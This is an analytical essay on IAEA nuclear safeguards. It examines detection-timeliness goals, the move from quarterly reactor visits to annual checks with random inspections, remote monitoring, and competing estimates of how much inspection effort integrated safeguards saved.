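Thomas Cochran, a physicist who had earlier argued that the significant quantities were too large, also criticised the goals for how quickly a loss should be detected. His *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005) accepted the IAEA's estimate that metal could be made into bomb parts in seven to ten days. By his reconstruction, American scientists had made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He therefore thought the one-month detection goal for such metal was far too long. Even if inspectors noticed a loss at once, he argued, the IAEA would barely have time to write a report to its Board. He wanted every detection goal set at the shortest estimated conversion time for the material. For spent fuel, that would mean visiting every power reactor each month, three times as often as under the old schedule.

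He also questioned how long a state without a reprocessing plant would need to build one. An Oak Ridge National Laboratory study concluded that a small, crude plant could start work four to six months after construction began and produce its first 10 kg of plutonium metal about a week later. A Sandia Laboratories study put the preparation time at about eight months with six technicians. Commercial operators let power reactor fuel cool for at least 180 days before reprocessing it. Waiting for fuel to cool would delay a state only if it took recently discharged fuel, and most ponds also hold older assemblies.

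These figures matter more for the annual schedule than for the quarterly one, because even a correct yearly conclusion that a state has no hidden plant could be out of date within the year. The state could start building one the day after the IAEA draws its conclusion, take spent fuel six months later and have its plutonium before the annual inventory check.

Enrichment plants may be even harder to find. Cochran quotes Marvin Miller, a safeguards specialist at MIT, who estimated that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kg of highly enriched uranium a year would need about 500 square metres of floor and less than 100 kilowatts of power. The machines run under vacuum, so they release very little. A state could make the plant smaller by starting with fresh reactor fuel, because the manufacturer has already done much of the enrichment. By Cochran's figures, making one significant quantity a year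 from natural uranium takes about 1,080 centrifuges of a type sold by Pakistan's smuggling network, compared with about 180 if the state starts with reactor fuel and uses it wastefully.

This seriously challenges the claim that the IAEA would find a hidden plant, but it is a weaker defence of quarterly visits. Cochran thought the one-to-three-month estimate for spent fuel was adequate, except in states with a declared reprocessing plant, where a government could take separated plutonium directly. His main remedy was to keep enrichment, reprocessing and stocks of separated weapon material out of non-nuclear-weapon states. As the table of conversion times shows, quarterly visits were already less useful if a state could convert material quickly.

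The IAEA does not appear to have answered Cochran directly, but it accepted the detection goals only as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, never as guarantees. An advisory group of outside specialists had proposed them on that basis in 1977. The IAEA's safeguards glossary says longer detection times may be acceptable where the agency has drawn and maintained a conclusion that there are no undeclared activities. According to FDD (2017), a Washington research institute, the IAEA in practice puts less weight on timeliness than on whether a significant quantity is missing over the whole accounting period. That makes the relaxation easier to understand, but it also supports part of Cochran's case, because prompt warning was already the less certain part of the old system.

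A better defence is that broader information could give governments earlier warning. Larrimore, a retired IAEA official who helped write the Safeguards Criteria, writes in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that safeguards should above all give the Board early warning, so that governments have time to act. In the two-month example, even when a quarterly visit comes in time, on average only one month remains before the state has its weapon parts. If the IAEA discovered a plant during its construction, governments might have several months, and no fuel would be missing yet. The IAEA also says that it reviews information about each state continuously, so a plant begun the day after the yearly conclusion would not necessarily stay hidden until the next one, though the IAEA would still have to notice the construction.

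Kuperman and colleagues argue that integrated safeguards require high confidence both that the IAEA can detect every clandestine plant in the country and that the state cannot send the material to a second country for processing. They consider both assumptions questionable, though they welcome less predictable inspections and the search for hidden sites. The IAEA's two examples of acquisition paths place every step within one state. A partner abroad would weaken the argument for fewer visits even if the evaluation of the first state were perfect. The size of the containers makes a secret shipment awkward, but under the new approach there might be no permanent camera at the pond to record the shipment leaving.

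### What is it worth to find nothing?

The worked example holds only if the IAEA has at least a 60% chance of finding a hidden plant, and nobody has measured the real chance. If it is 30%, cutting visits has increased the risk on the spent-fuel route, and the IAEA would have no direct way of knowing.

Pierre Goldschmidt headed the Department of Safeguards when it designed the new system. In *Strengthened Safeguards* (2001), he wrote that confidence in a finding of no indicators depends on the quality of the measures the IAEA uses to collect and analyse information. He described the process for declared material as highly structured and largely quantitative after decades of experience, while the process for undeclared activities was new and the IAEA was still refining it. He also acknowledged that the limits on complementary access reduced the agency's effectiveness.

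His answer was that analysts cross-check the information, so a government with a secret plant has to keep its account consistent with every source, year after year. A committee of department directors then reviews the evaluation and proposes a conclusion.

Bytchkov and Carlson argue in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* that inspectors may conclude a state is complying if they find no signs of a violation. They write that all safeguards assume a state which breaks its obligations will leave signs that inspectors should be able to detect, whether physical traces or contradictions in the information. On this view, the inference predates integrated safeguards, since an inspector who counts fuel assemblies and finds none missing also reasons from the absence of a sign.

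The comparison is fair, but inspectors can't calculate the chance of missing a hidden plant the way they can calculate the chance of missing an empty can in a sample of plutonium cans. They know how many cans there are, but nobody knows how many places a hidden plant might be in or how visible it would be.

The IAEA's defenders can also cite the record of the old system. Larrimore recounts that China confirmed in late 2002, in answer to IAEA inquiries, that it had supplied natural uranium to Iran in 1991. Iran had not reported the import of 1,800 kg or the places where it stored and processed the material. Routine inspections of declared sites continued during those eleven years. The case does not test the wider evaluation that justified fewer visits, because Iran had no Additional Protocol in force when the IAEA uncovered the import. It does support the assumption that secret work leaves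 evidence in other parties' records. However, that evidence took more than a decade to reach the IAEA, far longer than either a three-month or a one-year goal allows.

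## What replaced the scheduled visits?

The plan for ordinary power reactors was a yearly inventory check and a few unpredictable visits, but this would not work everywhere. Inspectors cannot check fuel that moves every day, or uranium powder in a factory, the way they check fuel assemblies standing in a pond. Cameras and radiation sensors took over part of the work at some sites, but the plan for ordinary reactors dropped both the permanent cameras and the quarterly visits.

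### What changed at each type of facility

Cooley described the new designs in 2001, while the IAEA was still reviewing them and working out what they would cost.

| Facility | Earlier practice | Design of 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Light water reactor without mixed-oxide fuel | Quarterly inspections, permanent cameras | Annual inventory check, unannounced inspections, temporary cameras during refuelling, seal on the core afterwards |
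| Light water reactor with fresh mixed-oxide fuel | Monthly inspections | The same core measures and annual check, plus seals or cameras on the fresh mixed-oxide fuel and a check of it every three months |
| Reactor refuelled while running | Up to 12 visits a year, cameras, fuel counters | Annual inventory check, cameras and counters kept, unannounced inspections of transfers to dry storage |
| Research reactor | At least one visit a year | Inventory checks at randomly chosen small reactors, extra unannounced inspections at powerful ones |
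| Spent fuel store | Three-month goal | One-year goal, annual inventory check, unannounced inspections where practical |
| Plant making low-enriched fuel | One-year goal, announced inspections | Unfinished in 2001; short-notice random inspections later |

The IAEA gave up the permanent cameras at ordinary reactors' storage ponds instead of having them send pictures to Vienna in place of inspectors' visits. The cameras had kept each fuel count valid until the next quarterly visit. Under a one-year goal, inspectors would count the fuel afresh every year, so the IAEA no longer needed an unbroken record between counts. No IAEA camera would record the pond between refuellings. If a container took fuel away in March, inspectors would learn of it only by finding fuel missing at the annual check or during an unannounced inspection.

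Sensors could replace visits more directly at reactors with fresh mixed-oxide fuel, the only case in the 2001 designs where Cooley offered transmitted data as an alternative to a visit.

Reactors that refuel while running, such as Canada's CANDU type, kept their instruments. Operators remove spent fuel from these cores throughout the year, and automatic counters record it leaving. Cooley proposed keeping the counters, and the seals and cameras at the ponds, because they were cheaper than the alternatives. The saving would come later, when operators move the fuel from the ponds to dry storage. Operators would declare each transfer in detail, and inspectors would check some of them unannounced.

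The IAEA treated research reactors above about 25 megawatts of thermal power differently from less powerful ones, because it judged that a less powerful reactor cannot produce a significant quantity of plutonium in a year (Curtis, Gitau and colleagues, 2013, *Opportunities for Process Monitoring Techniques at Delayed Access Facilities*, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, United States). For reactors with little nuclear material, the IAEA could choose at random which ones to check. It would make additional unannounced inspections of the more powerful reactors, because a state could use them to make undeclared plutonium.

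At plants that handle separated plutonium, inspectors gained almost nothing from the new goals. Curtis and colleagues note that the IAEA keeps inspectors continuously present at Rokkasho. Instruments there and at the mixed-oxide fuel plant under construction in Japan support demanding inspections that the IAEA has not relaxed.

The IAEA has since moved away from the 2001 design in at least one country. The United Arab Emirates has the broader conclusion, yet in 2025 the IAEA reported approving a procedure for safeguards equipment at the country's light water reactors to send data to the agency regularly. Better equipment has weakened Cooley's objections to the cost and unreliability of cameras.

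### The annual inventory check

The annual check, called a physical inventory verification, became the main visit to most reactors. The operator closes the books on an agreed date and lists every item on site. Inspectors compare the list with the accounts and then with the fuel.

Many reactors go longer than a year between refuellings, so the core may be closed on the day of the check. Inspectors then rely on the core seal and the record of the last refuelling. They can still inspect the pond, which holds most of the spent fuel. The IAEA has now approved a robot that moves across a pond and looks for the glow of irradiated fuel, which shortens the time inspectors spend beside it. Newer seals also let inspectors confirm on site that nobody has opened them, whereas inspectors had to take the older type back to headquarters for examination.

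Because the operator knows the date, a state could try to prepare for the check. Curtis and colleagues describe a tactic called borrowing, in which a state moves finished fuel assemblies from a fuel plant to a reactor to fill a gap in the reactor's inventory. Each site would then look complete when inspectors visited it. Unexpected visits to the fuel plant make borrowing riskier, because the state cannot be sure it will return the assemblies before inspectors arrive. Borrowed fuel would also be a poor substitute for spent fuel, because fresh fuel does not glow in water.

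### Short notice and no notice

The model agreement normally entitles a state to at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection, and in practice the IAEA often sets the date months ahead. The newer regime adds inspections on dates the state does not know in advance.

For a short-notice random inspection, the IAEA chooses the date by lot and tells the state shortly before inspectors arrive. For an unannounced inspection, it gives no warning of the time, the place or what the inspectors will do. The model agreement had allowed unannounced inspections since 1971, but the IAEA now wanted them to be a regular part of its work. Cooley listed three conditions for making them effective:

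- Inspectors can come at any time that serves the purpose of the inspection.
- They can start work promptly once they arrive.
- The IAEA can make its travel and other arrangements without the state's authorities knowing.

Keeping the arrangements for an inspection secret may be the hardest condition to meet. An inspector who needs a new visa, an official escort or a permit to carry radiation detectors alerts the government to a possible visit before leaving Vienna. States can help by issuing long-term visas, and inspectors who already work nearby can reach a site with less preparation. Cooley accepted that some states and facilities would be unable to meet the conditions, so the IAEA also designed alternatives for them.

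Inspectors can also lose time at the gate. Curtis and colleagues list reasons for delay, genuine or invented: the national inspector has not arrived, the right employee is away, visitors need safety training, part of the plant is contaminated, or the guards do not know the rules. How much a delay matters depends on the facility. In two hours, reactor staff could do little to hide the absence of a five-metre fuel assembly, but staff at a fuel factory might be able to stop an undeclared production run and clear away the pellets.

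The IAEA agrees with each state on how many random inspections there will be and how much notice they require. If the number of inspections is an exact quota, a government can count the visits and know when it has had the last one for the year. The IAEA can avoid this by treating the number as an average or an upper limit.

### The operator's mailbox

At a fuel plant, material constantly arrives, changes form and leaves. An annual check shows what is present on one day, but a large amount may have passed through since the previous check. Inspectors used to have to attend many of these movements to verify the flow. With short-notice inspections, they rely on a mailbox, an electronic store where the operator posts declarations at agreed intervals. The declarations cover the plant's stock, receipts, shipments and operations.

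The mailbox works only if the operator cannot change an entry after posting it. Suppose a plant posts an entry every evening, and on Monday it declares that it has received twelve cylinders of uranium. Inspectors arrive on Wednesday with two hours' notice, open the mailbox and look for the twelve cylinders. If they find fifteen, the operator cannot correct Monday's entry. The operator must therefore decide whether to lie before knowing whether anyone will check.

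A few visits can then test a year of entries. If the plant posts 300 entries a year and 30 are false, five random visits have about a 41% chance of catching at least one false entry, and ten visits about 65%, assuming inspectors always recognise a false entry if they check it on the day. If only one entry is false, five visits have less than a 2% chance of catching it. The mailbox is therefore better at exposing a long series of small diversions than a single large one, which the annual inventory check is more likely to find. Inspectors also need to arrive while the material is still on site, or they will have nothing to compare with the entry.

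In 2023 the IAEA reported new or improved procedures for short-notice random inspections at plants in Kazakhstan that convert uranium and make it into fuel. These plants handle less sensitive material than Rokkasho, but their uranium is in bulk form, which makes diversion and undeclared production harder to detect.

A state might, for example, process undeclared uranium at an ordinary fuel plant. If that uranium had the same enrichment as the declared uranium, environmental samples would look normal. Curtis and colleagues suggested placing a camera and a radiation sensor at the furnace that hardens the fuel pellets. The instruments would count the trays entering the furnace, and the IAEA would compare the total with the mailbox entries. They thought this would work, but the instruments would probably cost more to develop, install and maintain than they were worth.

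### Twenty reactors

A hypothetical country with twenty ordinary light water reactors illustrates how much protection random visits provide. Under the old timetable, each reactor receives one inventory check and three interim visits a year, for a total of 80 visits. Under the new arrangement, each still receives its inventory check, but inspectors make only four random interim visits a year across the country, each to a different reactor, which reduces the total to 24.

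The chance that a particular reactor receives an interim visit is 4 ÷ 20, or 20%. For two particular reactors, the chance that inspectors visit at least one is higher:

1 − (16 × 15) ÷ (20 × 19) = 37%

The 20% figure matters more because a single large reactor discharges enough plutonium each year for many weapons, so a state would not need to take any from a second reactor.

Inspectors who visit in February also cannot detect a removal of fuel in July. The table assumes that each interim visit is equally likely to fall on any day between annual checks.

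| What must happen | One given reactor | At least one of two |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit at some point in the year | 20% | 37% |
| They visit after fuel goes missing halfway through the year | 10% | 19% |
| They visit within two months of the removal | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| They visit within two months and notice the loss half the time | 1.7% | 3.3% |

The last row accounts for what inspectors do during a visit. If they only check the seal on the core and the accounting records, they will not discover that assemblies are missing from the pond. If they count the assemblies without measuring them, they may miss a dummy assembly. Even a thorough inspection of the pond would not reveal a secret workshop across the road.

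In the earlier calculation, conversion took two months, and scheduled quarterly visits gave no timely warning against a government that planned around them. Four random visits a year, spread across the twenty reactors, give a 3.3% chance of timely warning. Inspectors would have to visit each reactor at random about 4.2 times a year to have an even chance of arriving within any given two-month period. That is about 83 interim visits a year for the twenty reactors, more than the total under the old timetable.

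Cheap random inspections therefore cannot guarantee early warning of a quick theft from a pond. However, the government cannot be sure of escaping detection, and even a small risk may deter it because discovery would have serious consequences. How much risk a government will accept is a political judgement that cannot be calculated, so the case for fewer visits still rests mainly on the broader conclusion.

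Random visits work better against misuse that takes a long time. If a state spent the whole year irradiating undeclared uranium in one of the reactors, any interim visit could catch it, so the full 20% chance would apply, before allowing for what inspectors might miss. This helps explain why the IAEA wanted more unannounced inspections at powerful research reactors, where making enough plutonium for a weapon could take months.

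How the IAEA draws lots also affects what operators can predict. If inspectors never return to the same reactor within a year, its operator knows after one interim visit that no other will come before the annual check. If every draw instead included all twenty reactors, a given reactor's chance of at least one visit would fall slightly, to 18.5%, but an operator could never rule out another visit.

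### How remote monitoring works

The IAEA often leaves instruments running when no inspector is present. As the IAEA explains, these instruments may send their data to headquarters, or they may store it for inspectors to review during their next visit. Only the sites that send data are under remote monitoring. For a camera above a spent fuel pond, the process has six steps:

1. **Sensor.** The camera takes pictures at set intervals or when something moves. Other instruments may record radiation or the opening of an electronic seal. Each record carries the time.
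2. **Authentication.** The camera uses a secret digital key to add a signature to each picture. If anyone changes the picture afterwards, the signature no longer matches. The time and a running number help the IAEA detect an old picture that someone has sent again.
3. **Encryption.** The equipment scrambles the data so that outsiders cannot read it. This protects the plant's confidential information. Encryption does not by itself prove that the data is genuine, which is why authentication is a separate step.
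4. **Transmission.** The data travels to the IAEA over a communications network. If the connection fails, the equipment can keep the records and send them later.
5. **Review.** Staff check the signatures, look for gaps and compare the events with what the operator declared. Software can pick out the pictures that show a fuel container or some other relevant object.
6. **Visit.** Inspectors or technicians go to the site if equipment fails, if a seal appears broken or if the operator cannot explain an event from the records.

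A valid signature shows that a particular camera produced a picture and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the camera was viewing the real scene. Someone could place a photograph in front of the lens, or move a radioactive source towards a detector to imitate the movement of fuel. The IAEA therefore puts instruments in housings that reveal tampering and often uses two kinds of sensor at the same place. Inspectors still need to examine the housings, check that the instruments point at the right things and verify the material itself.

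Reviewing surveillance images can take a lot of time because most of them show nothing happening. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised deep-learning software to analyse these images at seven facilities in Canada and had validated it for one in Japan. The agency reported that the software substantially reduced the time inspectors spent on review. Inspectors would still have to follow up on anything the software identified and test whether it missed important events.

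Faults have become uncommon. The IAEA reported that its digital cameras, radiation instruments, electronic seals and other unattended systems were available more than 99.9% of the time when it needed them. It calculates availability as one minus the ratio of failures to uses. This gives every failure equal weight, although a short failure while a fuel container is leaving matters far more than a long one during a quiet week.

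### Where the IAEA uses remote monitoring

At the end of 2013, 278 remote monitoring systems at 123 facilities sent data to the IAEA. The IAEA counted 148 such facilities in 2021, 159 in 2022 and 165 in 2023, the latest available figure. It reports that inspectors worked at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2023, so about one in eight had remote monitoring. Many of the others hold too little nuclear material to justify the equipment.

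Remote monitoring has grown, but the number of cameras has hardly changed. The IAEA maintained 1,378 cameras in 2021 and 1,376 in 2023, and Xinhua reported nearly 1,400 for 2025. The IAEA therefore seems to have been connecting equipment it already had, or replacing older equipment with models that can send data. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*, a list of the IAEA's funding priorities, includes wider use of remote monitoring.

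The IAEA can use integrated safeguards and remote monitoring independently of each other. It has introduced remote data transmission at nuclear material stores in India and the United Kingdom, though neither country is eligible for the broader conclusion. This is because the United Kingdom is a nuclear-weapon state and India's agreement covers only specified facilities and material, as the IAEA explained in *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020). The IAEA said the data made verification at the Indian store more efficient. That gain came from better information about one declared site, so it did not depend on finding that the rest of the country contained no undeclared activity.

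Remote monitoring is most useful where material moves often or where inspectors cannot easily reach it again. In Canada, the IAEA is adding cameras and unattended instruments to follow spent fuel from CANDU reactors to dry storage, and expects it may need fewer inspectors on site. At Chornobyl in Ukraine, a central store for spent fuel from other power stations relies on unattended instruments that send their data off site. Finland is building a deep underground repository for spent fuel, and the IAEA and the European Commission have built a first version of a system to monitor the fuel in near real time. After burial, inspectors cannot open the containers to repeat a doubtful measurement.

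The equipment is expensive to own as well as to install. By mid-2023 the IAEA had nearly 54,000 pieces of safeguards equipment, including cameras, laboratory instruments and computers, which had cost more than €255 million. It expected that from the late 2020s the cost of replacing them would rise well above its usual funding. Some sensors may still be cheaper than repeated visits, but the comparison has to include repairs and replacements.

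### Help from national inspectors

Many states have their own nuclear inspectors, who could reduce the IAEA's work by taking measurements, sharing equipment or preparing a site before IAEA inspectors arrive. In 2001 Cooley said the IAEA had not yet decided how far to build this cooperation into integrated safeguards, and its experts were still working out the conditions for it.

In its 2025 report, the IAEA said that national and regional authorities had cooperated by supplying cameras for joint use and developing software to analyse the data. Sharing a camera avoids the expense of installing two at the same pond. It also makes authentication more important, because the authority helping to run the equipment may belong to the government whose declarations the IAEA is checking. If only the camera can sign its pictures, but the IAEA and the authority can both verify the signature, each can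 use the pictures without being able to forge them.

Surprise is harder when inspections are shared. If the IAEA calls the national inspectorate before every visit, it cannot meet Cooley's condition that the state's authorities know nothing of the arrangements, but without a call its inspectors may have to wait at the gate for their national colleagues. A regional body such as Euratom is more independent of any one government, but its inspectors would also need to keep the date secret. The IAEA can rely more on national measurements for the scheduled annual check if it selects and repeats some of them itself.

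### How the IAEA now sets the number of visits

The IAEA no longer has to follow a standard design for each type of facility. In 2024 it completed a revised procedure, based on acquisition path analysis, for states with the broader conclusion. Specialists from thirteen countries and the European Commission helped it describe a model hidden plant, with standard times for processing a significant quantity. Analysts use these times to classify each path as taking two years or less, two to five years, or five years or more.

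Shorter acquisition paths and more sensitive materials require a higher chance of detection. The state evaluation group then decides what inspectors will do, how often and how thoroughly. It may let one visit serve several purposes, or take account of facilities that are close together. If a reactor and a spent fuel store share a site, one team could verify the reactor's inventory and then check the store's seals, where separate rules for each facility might have led to two trips.

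By mid-2025 the IAEA had used the revised method to write or update its approaches for 45 states with the broader conclusion. A state whose shortest path would take more than five years can expect less attention to its spent fuel than one that could complete a path within two years.

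## How much inspection effort did the trade save?

The IAEA does not publish the number of inspection days it has saved by visiting spent fuel less often. *Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation* (Cooley, Khlebnikov and colleagues, 2022), by Russian and American specialists, found no evidence that anyone had ever systematically documented savings in safeguards work. Existing estimates imply savings of anywhere from a few hundred to more than 12,000 person-days a year. The low estimates are much more plausible because they fit what inspectors did at reactors.

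### Direct estimates

In 2004 Xerri and Nackaerts estimated the saving from integrated safeguards at about 5% of all inspection person-days, and about 20% at reactors and plants that make low-enriched fuel. The two percentages are consistent if those facilities took about a quarter of all inspection effort, which is plausible because Cooley's 2001 paper put the share for ordinary light water reactors alone at about 20%. In 1993 the IAEA spent between 8,200 and 8,500 person-days on inspections worldwide, and 5% of that is a little over 400. The estimate is early, however. Japan, which has one of the largest nuclear industries under safeguards, only entered integrated safeguards in September 2004.

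Cooley and colleagues write that ending routine quarterly inspections saved "several hundred days" at light water reactors, but they don't say over what period. A rough calculation suggests this could be a yearly figure. In the hypothetical country with twenty reactors, visits fell from 80 a year to 24. The IAEA's 1985 model year for one reactor averages about 2.5 person-days a visit, so 56 fewer visits would save about 140 person-days. Three or four countries of that size would together save several hundred a year.

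Remote monitoring saved about 277 person-days in 2010, according to the IAEA's *Annual Report 2010*. The agency then had 258 systems sending data from 102 facilities, so the average saving was less than three person-days per facility. It warned that the saving was hard to quantify because remote monitoring had become part of many inspection plans and could not be judged in isolation. Adding the 277 days to the savings from integrated safeguards could therefore count some savings twice. For example, if inspectors stop making a visit because the IAEA has both a longer timeliness goal and a camera that sends pictures, the saving could be attributed to either change.

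The states in Rockwood's survey reported fewer visits, which supports the direction of these estimates but not their size. The number of visits can fall while person-days stay the same if longer inspections replace short ones, and the states with little or no nuclear activity received few visits to begin with.

### A regression on the IAEA's yearly figures

In 2024 a researcher published the first systematic statistical test of these savings, and the result was far larger than any direct estimate. The researcher applied linear regression to data from the IAEA's annual reports and safeguards statements for 1980 to 2022. This method estimated how much the yearly total of person-days changed with each of several variables when the others stayed the same.

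The researcher expected three innovations to reduce person-days and four kinds of workload growth to increase them. The researcher also included the year as an eighth variable, to allow for a general upward trend.

| Variable | Expected effect on person-days | Estimate with all variables included |
|---|---|---|
| States under integrated safeguards | Fewer | 176 fewer for each further state |
| Remote data streams | Fewer | About 2.5 more for each further stream |
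| Voluntary funding from member states | Fewer | No significant effect |
| Additional Protocols in force | More | More, by an amount similar to the saving from integrated safeguards |
| Enrichment and reprocessing plants | More | More |
| All nuclear facilities | More | No significant effect |
| Significant quantities under safeguards | More | No significant effect |

The estimate for integrated safeguards changed only slightly, to 178, when the researcher dropped the count of facilities to get a better-fitting model. It also remained large and negative in a model whose only variables were integrated safeguards, Additional Protocols and the year.

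The result for remote data contradicted the researcher's hypothesis. One suggested explanation was that inspectors used the time they saved for other work in the field. Another possibility is that the IAEA installs the equipment where its workload is already growing, so the data streams don't cause the extra inspection days. The figure of 2.5 person-days per stream can't literally be the work each stream adds. The IAEA had more than 1,790 streams in 2022, so this would mean almost 4,500 extra person-days a year from equipment meant to replace work on site.

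The researcher then repeated the test using the number of inspections instead of person-days. With all eight variables in the model, integrated safeguards had no significant effect. The Additional Protocol did, but its sign had reversed, so that more Protocols were associated with fewer inspections. A saving from integrated safeguards appeared only when the researcher removed every measure of workload, leaving the three innovations, with or without the year. In that reduced model, each additional state under integrated safeguards was associated with about 9.5 fewer inspections a year. The model explained little of the variation in the data, and the researcher warned against using it for prediction.

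The two estimates are also hard to reconcile. If an additional state saves 176 person-days and 9.5 inspections, each avoided inspection would have taken between 18 and 19 person-days, whereas a visit to a light water reactor took about two and a half.

### Could each state save 176 person-days?

Forty-seven states were under integrated safeguards throughout 2010. If the IAEA saved 176 person-days of inspection per state, it would have saved about 8,300 that year, roughly as many as all its inspections took in 1993. At the same rate, it would have saved about 12,100 in 2022, when 69 states were under integrated safeguards.

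| Basis of the estimate | What it covers | Person-days saved |
|---|---|---|
| Xerri and Nackaerts, 5% | Integrated safeguards | A little over 400 a year, on the 1993 total |
| Cooley and colleagues | End of quarterly visits to light water reactors | Several hundred, period not given |
| IAEA | Remote monitoring in 2010 | About 277 |
| Regression, 47 states | Integrated safeguards in 2010 | About 8,300 |
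| Regression, 69 states | Integrated safeguards in 2022 | About 12,100 |

The list for 2010 includes the Holy See, Monaco and Palau, where the IAEA had almost nothing to inspect and therefore almost no effort to save. The regression counts each of them as one state, just like Japan or Canada. An average saving of 176 person-days per state seems too high for such a list. Only about a third of the 47 states had working power reactors, so if the others saved nothing, those states would each have had to save more than 500 person-days on average. Armenia and Slovenia had only one working reactor each, and even the hypothetical country with twenty reactors saves only about 140 person-days.

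Some of the states also had fuel plants and research centres, which can take far more inspection effort than a power reactor. Savings there would raise the total above the light water reactor estimate, but a twentyfold increase seems unlikely.

The main statistical difficulty is that most of these variables rose together. Between 1980 and 2022 the IAEA had more and more nuclear material to check, along with more facilities, Protocols and data streams. The number of states under integrated safeguards also grew, and all of them already had a Protocol. Suppose that five states bring a Protocol into force each year and five others enter integrated safeguards. If each Protocol adds 200 person-days and integrated safeguards remove 176 per state, the yearly total rises by 120. Data of this kind cannot distinguish that case from one in which each Protocol adds 24 person-days and integrated safeguards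 save nothing, because the total again rises by 120.

The regression can separate the effects of the two counts only in periods when they grow at different speeds, and there are few such periods. The study has at most 43 yearly observations for its eight variables. No state was under integrated safeguards before 2001, so about half of those years show only what happened without them. Other events can therefore be mistaken for effects of the policy. For example, Iran received 432 inspections in 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Nuclear Oversight Grew in 2019*, and the regression had no variable for the special demands of verification there.

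Even if the estimates were right, the extra work under a Protocol would cancel most of the saving from integrated safeguards. The researcher regarded that work as temporary, but a Protocol stays in force after a state enters integrated safeguards, and the model continues to count its effect. The two effects are similar in size, so the model's estimate of inspection effort under integrated safeguards is close to the level before the state signed the Protocol.

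The regression is reasonable evidence that integrated safeguards reduced inspection effort compared with what the Protocol alone would have required, but poor evidence of the size of the reduction. The researcher also found that the yearly number of inspections levelled off from the mid-2000s, which fits the spread of integrated safeguards to countries with many reactors.

### A plutonium site in Japan

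Japan was the first country with an extensive nuclear industry to enter integrated safeguards. The IAEA applied the new approach to all the country's light water reactors in September 2004 and to its low-enriched fuel plants in January 2005. But the more detailed figures come from a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai and the large site around it, where inspectors had much more to do.

*Integrated Safeguards for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF)*, by Nagatani, Asano and colleagues, reports that before the change the plant made mixed-oxide fuel for two fast reactors, and its powder and pellets fell under the one-month timeliness goal. Inspectors made eleven two-day visits a year, each taking 14 person-days, and the annual inventory check took about 25 person-days more. The total for this one plant was about 179 person-days a year, as much as the regression associates with one additional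 state.

The operator's staff spent more than twice as many days supporting the inspectors. They also stopped production for 25 days a year so the plutonium would be in storage and ready to count. Reducing inspection effort could therefore benefit the plant more than the IAEA.

Knowing more about the rest of Japan did not provide an easy way to reduce this work. An advisory group told the IAEA to keep its formal goal for mixed oxide that was not yet in finished assemblies at light water reactors. The Japanese operator proposed to meet the goal by other means:

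- The operator would send its accounts more often, for example every week instead of every month, and inspectors would use them to look for missing plutonium at the same interval.
- Instruments throughout the plant would measure material as it moved and send the results to the inspectors' office.
- Inspectors would choose random dates for their interim visits and give only short notice.

Under the proposed procedure, inspectors would announce a visit at 8:30 a.m. The operator would list all items within 20 minutes, and inspectors would choose their sample and start checking by 9:00, when staff normally began to move material. The operator would keep the plant running and hold back only the selected items. The operator expected to recover 22 days of production a year.

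The IAEA extended the idea to the whole site, which also contained a reprocessing plant, and began a three-year trial there in 2008. Kikuchi, Iso and colleagues report in *The site approach* that unattended instruments covered almost every boundary between the areas holding different kinds of material. The IAEA planned 30 to 36 random inspections a year across the site, with access within two hours, and kept its resident inspectors at the reprocessing plant.

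Inspection person-days for Japan's national inspectors fell by about 30%. The saving in staff time was smaller because two inspectors had to stand by in case the IAEA announced a random inspection. Kikuchi and colleagues thought the IAEA might achieve a similar reduction, because its inspectors and Japan's inspected together, but they gave no measured figure for the agency.

The 30% saving also came from a different source than the savings at ordinary reactors, which depended on information about the rest of the country. The broader conclusion allowed the new approach, but the site still had to meet a one-month goal. Inspectors saved time because they knew more about the plutonium inside the site and no longer came on fixed dates.

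### Work that inspectors no longer do on site

Person-days exclude the work of analysts in Vienna who study satellite images, technicians who repair cameras, and plant employees who prepare lists at short notice. Some of the apparent saving is therefore work that has shifted to other people.

In 2010, staff at IAEA headquarters evaluated more than 17,000 reports and declarations from states, bought 377 commercial satellite images and finished evaluation reports on 110 states. The IAEA acquired 1,768 satellite images in 2023 and more than 2,800 in 2025. Not all of this growth is due to integrated safeguards, since the IAEA also evaluates states without the broader conclusion and monitors countries that its inspectors cannot enter. But the case for fewer reactor visits depends on such work, which a comparison of inspection person-days leaves out.

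National authorities took on some of the work. At the Japanese site, a national laboratory analysed all the samples taken for chemical measurement and shared its results with the IAEA, which could then ship fewer samples to its own laboratories. National inspectors also helped coordinate visits with the operators. The IAEA saved transport and laboratory time, but Japan had to run a laboratory whose results the agency could trust.

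Operators at the plutonium fuel plant gained production time and had fewer inspections to prepare for. In return, they had to report more often, share their schedules in advance and be ready for inspectors on almost any working day. The plant could list its stock in 20 minutes because it already had a computerised accounting system. A plant without such a system would have to pay for one first.

Some savings also had little to do with the broader conclusion. Cooley and colleagues say that regional offices in Toronto and Tokyo doubled the number of inspection days inspectors could conduct and reduced travel costs. One operator arranged work at three facilities so that one team could inspect them all. Better instruments and computers also saved effort. A simple comparison of inspection effort in Japan or Canada before and after integrated safeguards would include these gains, because both countries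 had IAEA inspectors based nearby.

A fall in person-days is a saving only if the IAEA remains as likely to detect cheating. Specialists began trying to develop a single measure of safeguards effectiveness in 1979 and never succeeded. Cooley and colleagues propose treating the broader conclusion as a sign that safeguards in a state have been effective. But the IAEA reduces inspections because it has drawn that conclusion, so the conclusion cannot be independent proof that the reduction was safe.

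### Spending and yearly totals

The IAEA's regular budget spending on nuclear verification, which funds safeguards, rose 30% from €110.2 million in 2010 to €142.9 million in 2019. Cooley and colleagues call this "practically stable" because they compare each year with the one before and round the ratio to 1.0. That rounding hides growth of about 3% a year, which adds up over nine years, although some of it was probably inflation.

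The workload grew as well, so total spending alone says little about efficiency.

| | 2010 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular budget spending | €110.2 million | €142.9 million | +30% |
| Spending per state | €629,000 | €781,000 | +24% |
| Significant quantities under safeguards | 172,200 | 216,400 | +26% |
| Facilities and other accounting areas | 1,170 | 1,324 | +13% |
| Spending per significant quantity | €640 | €660 | +3% |

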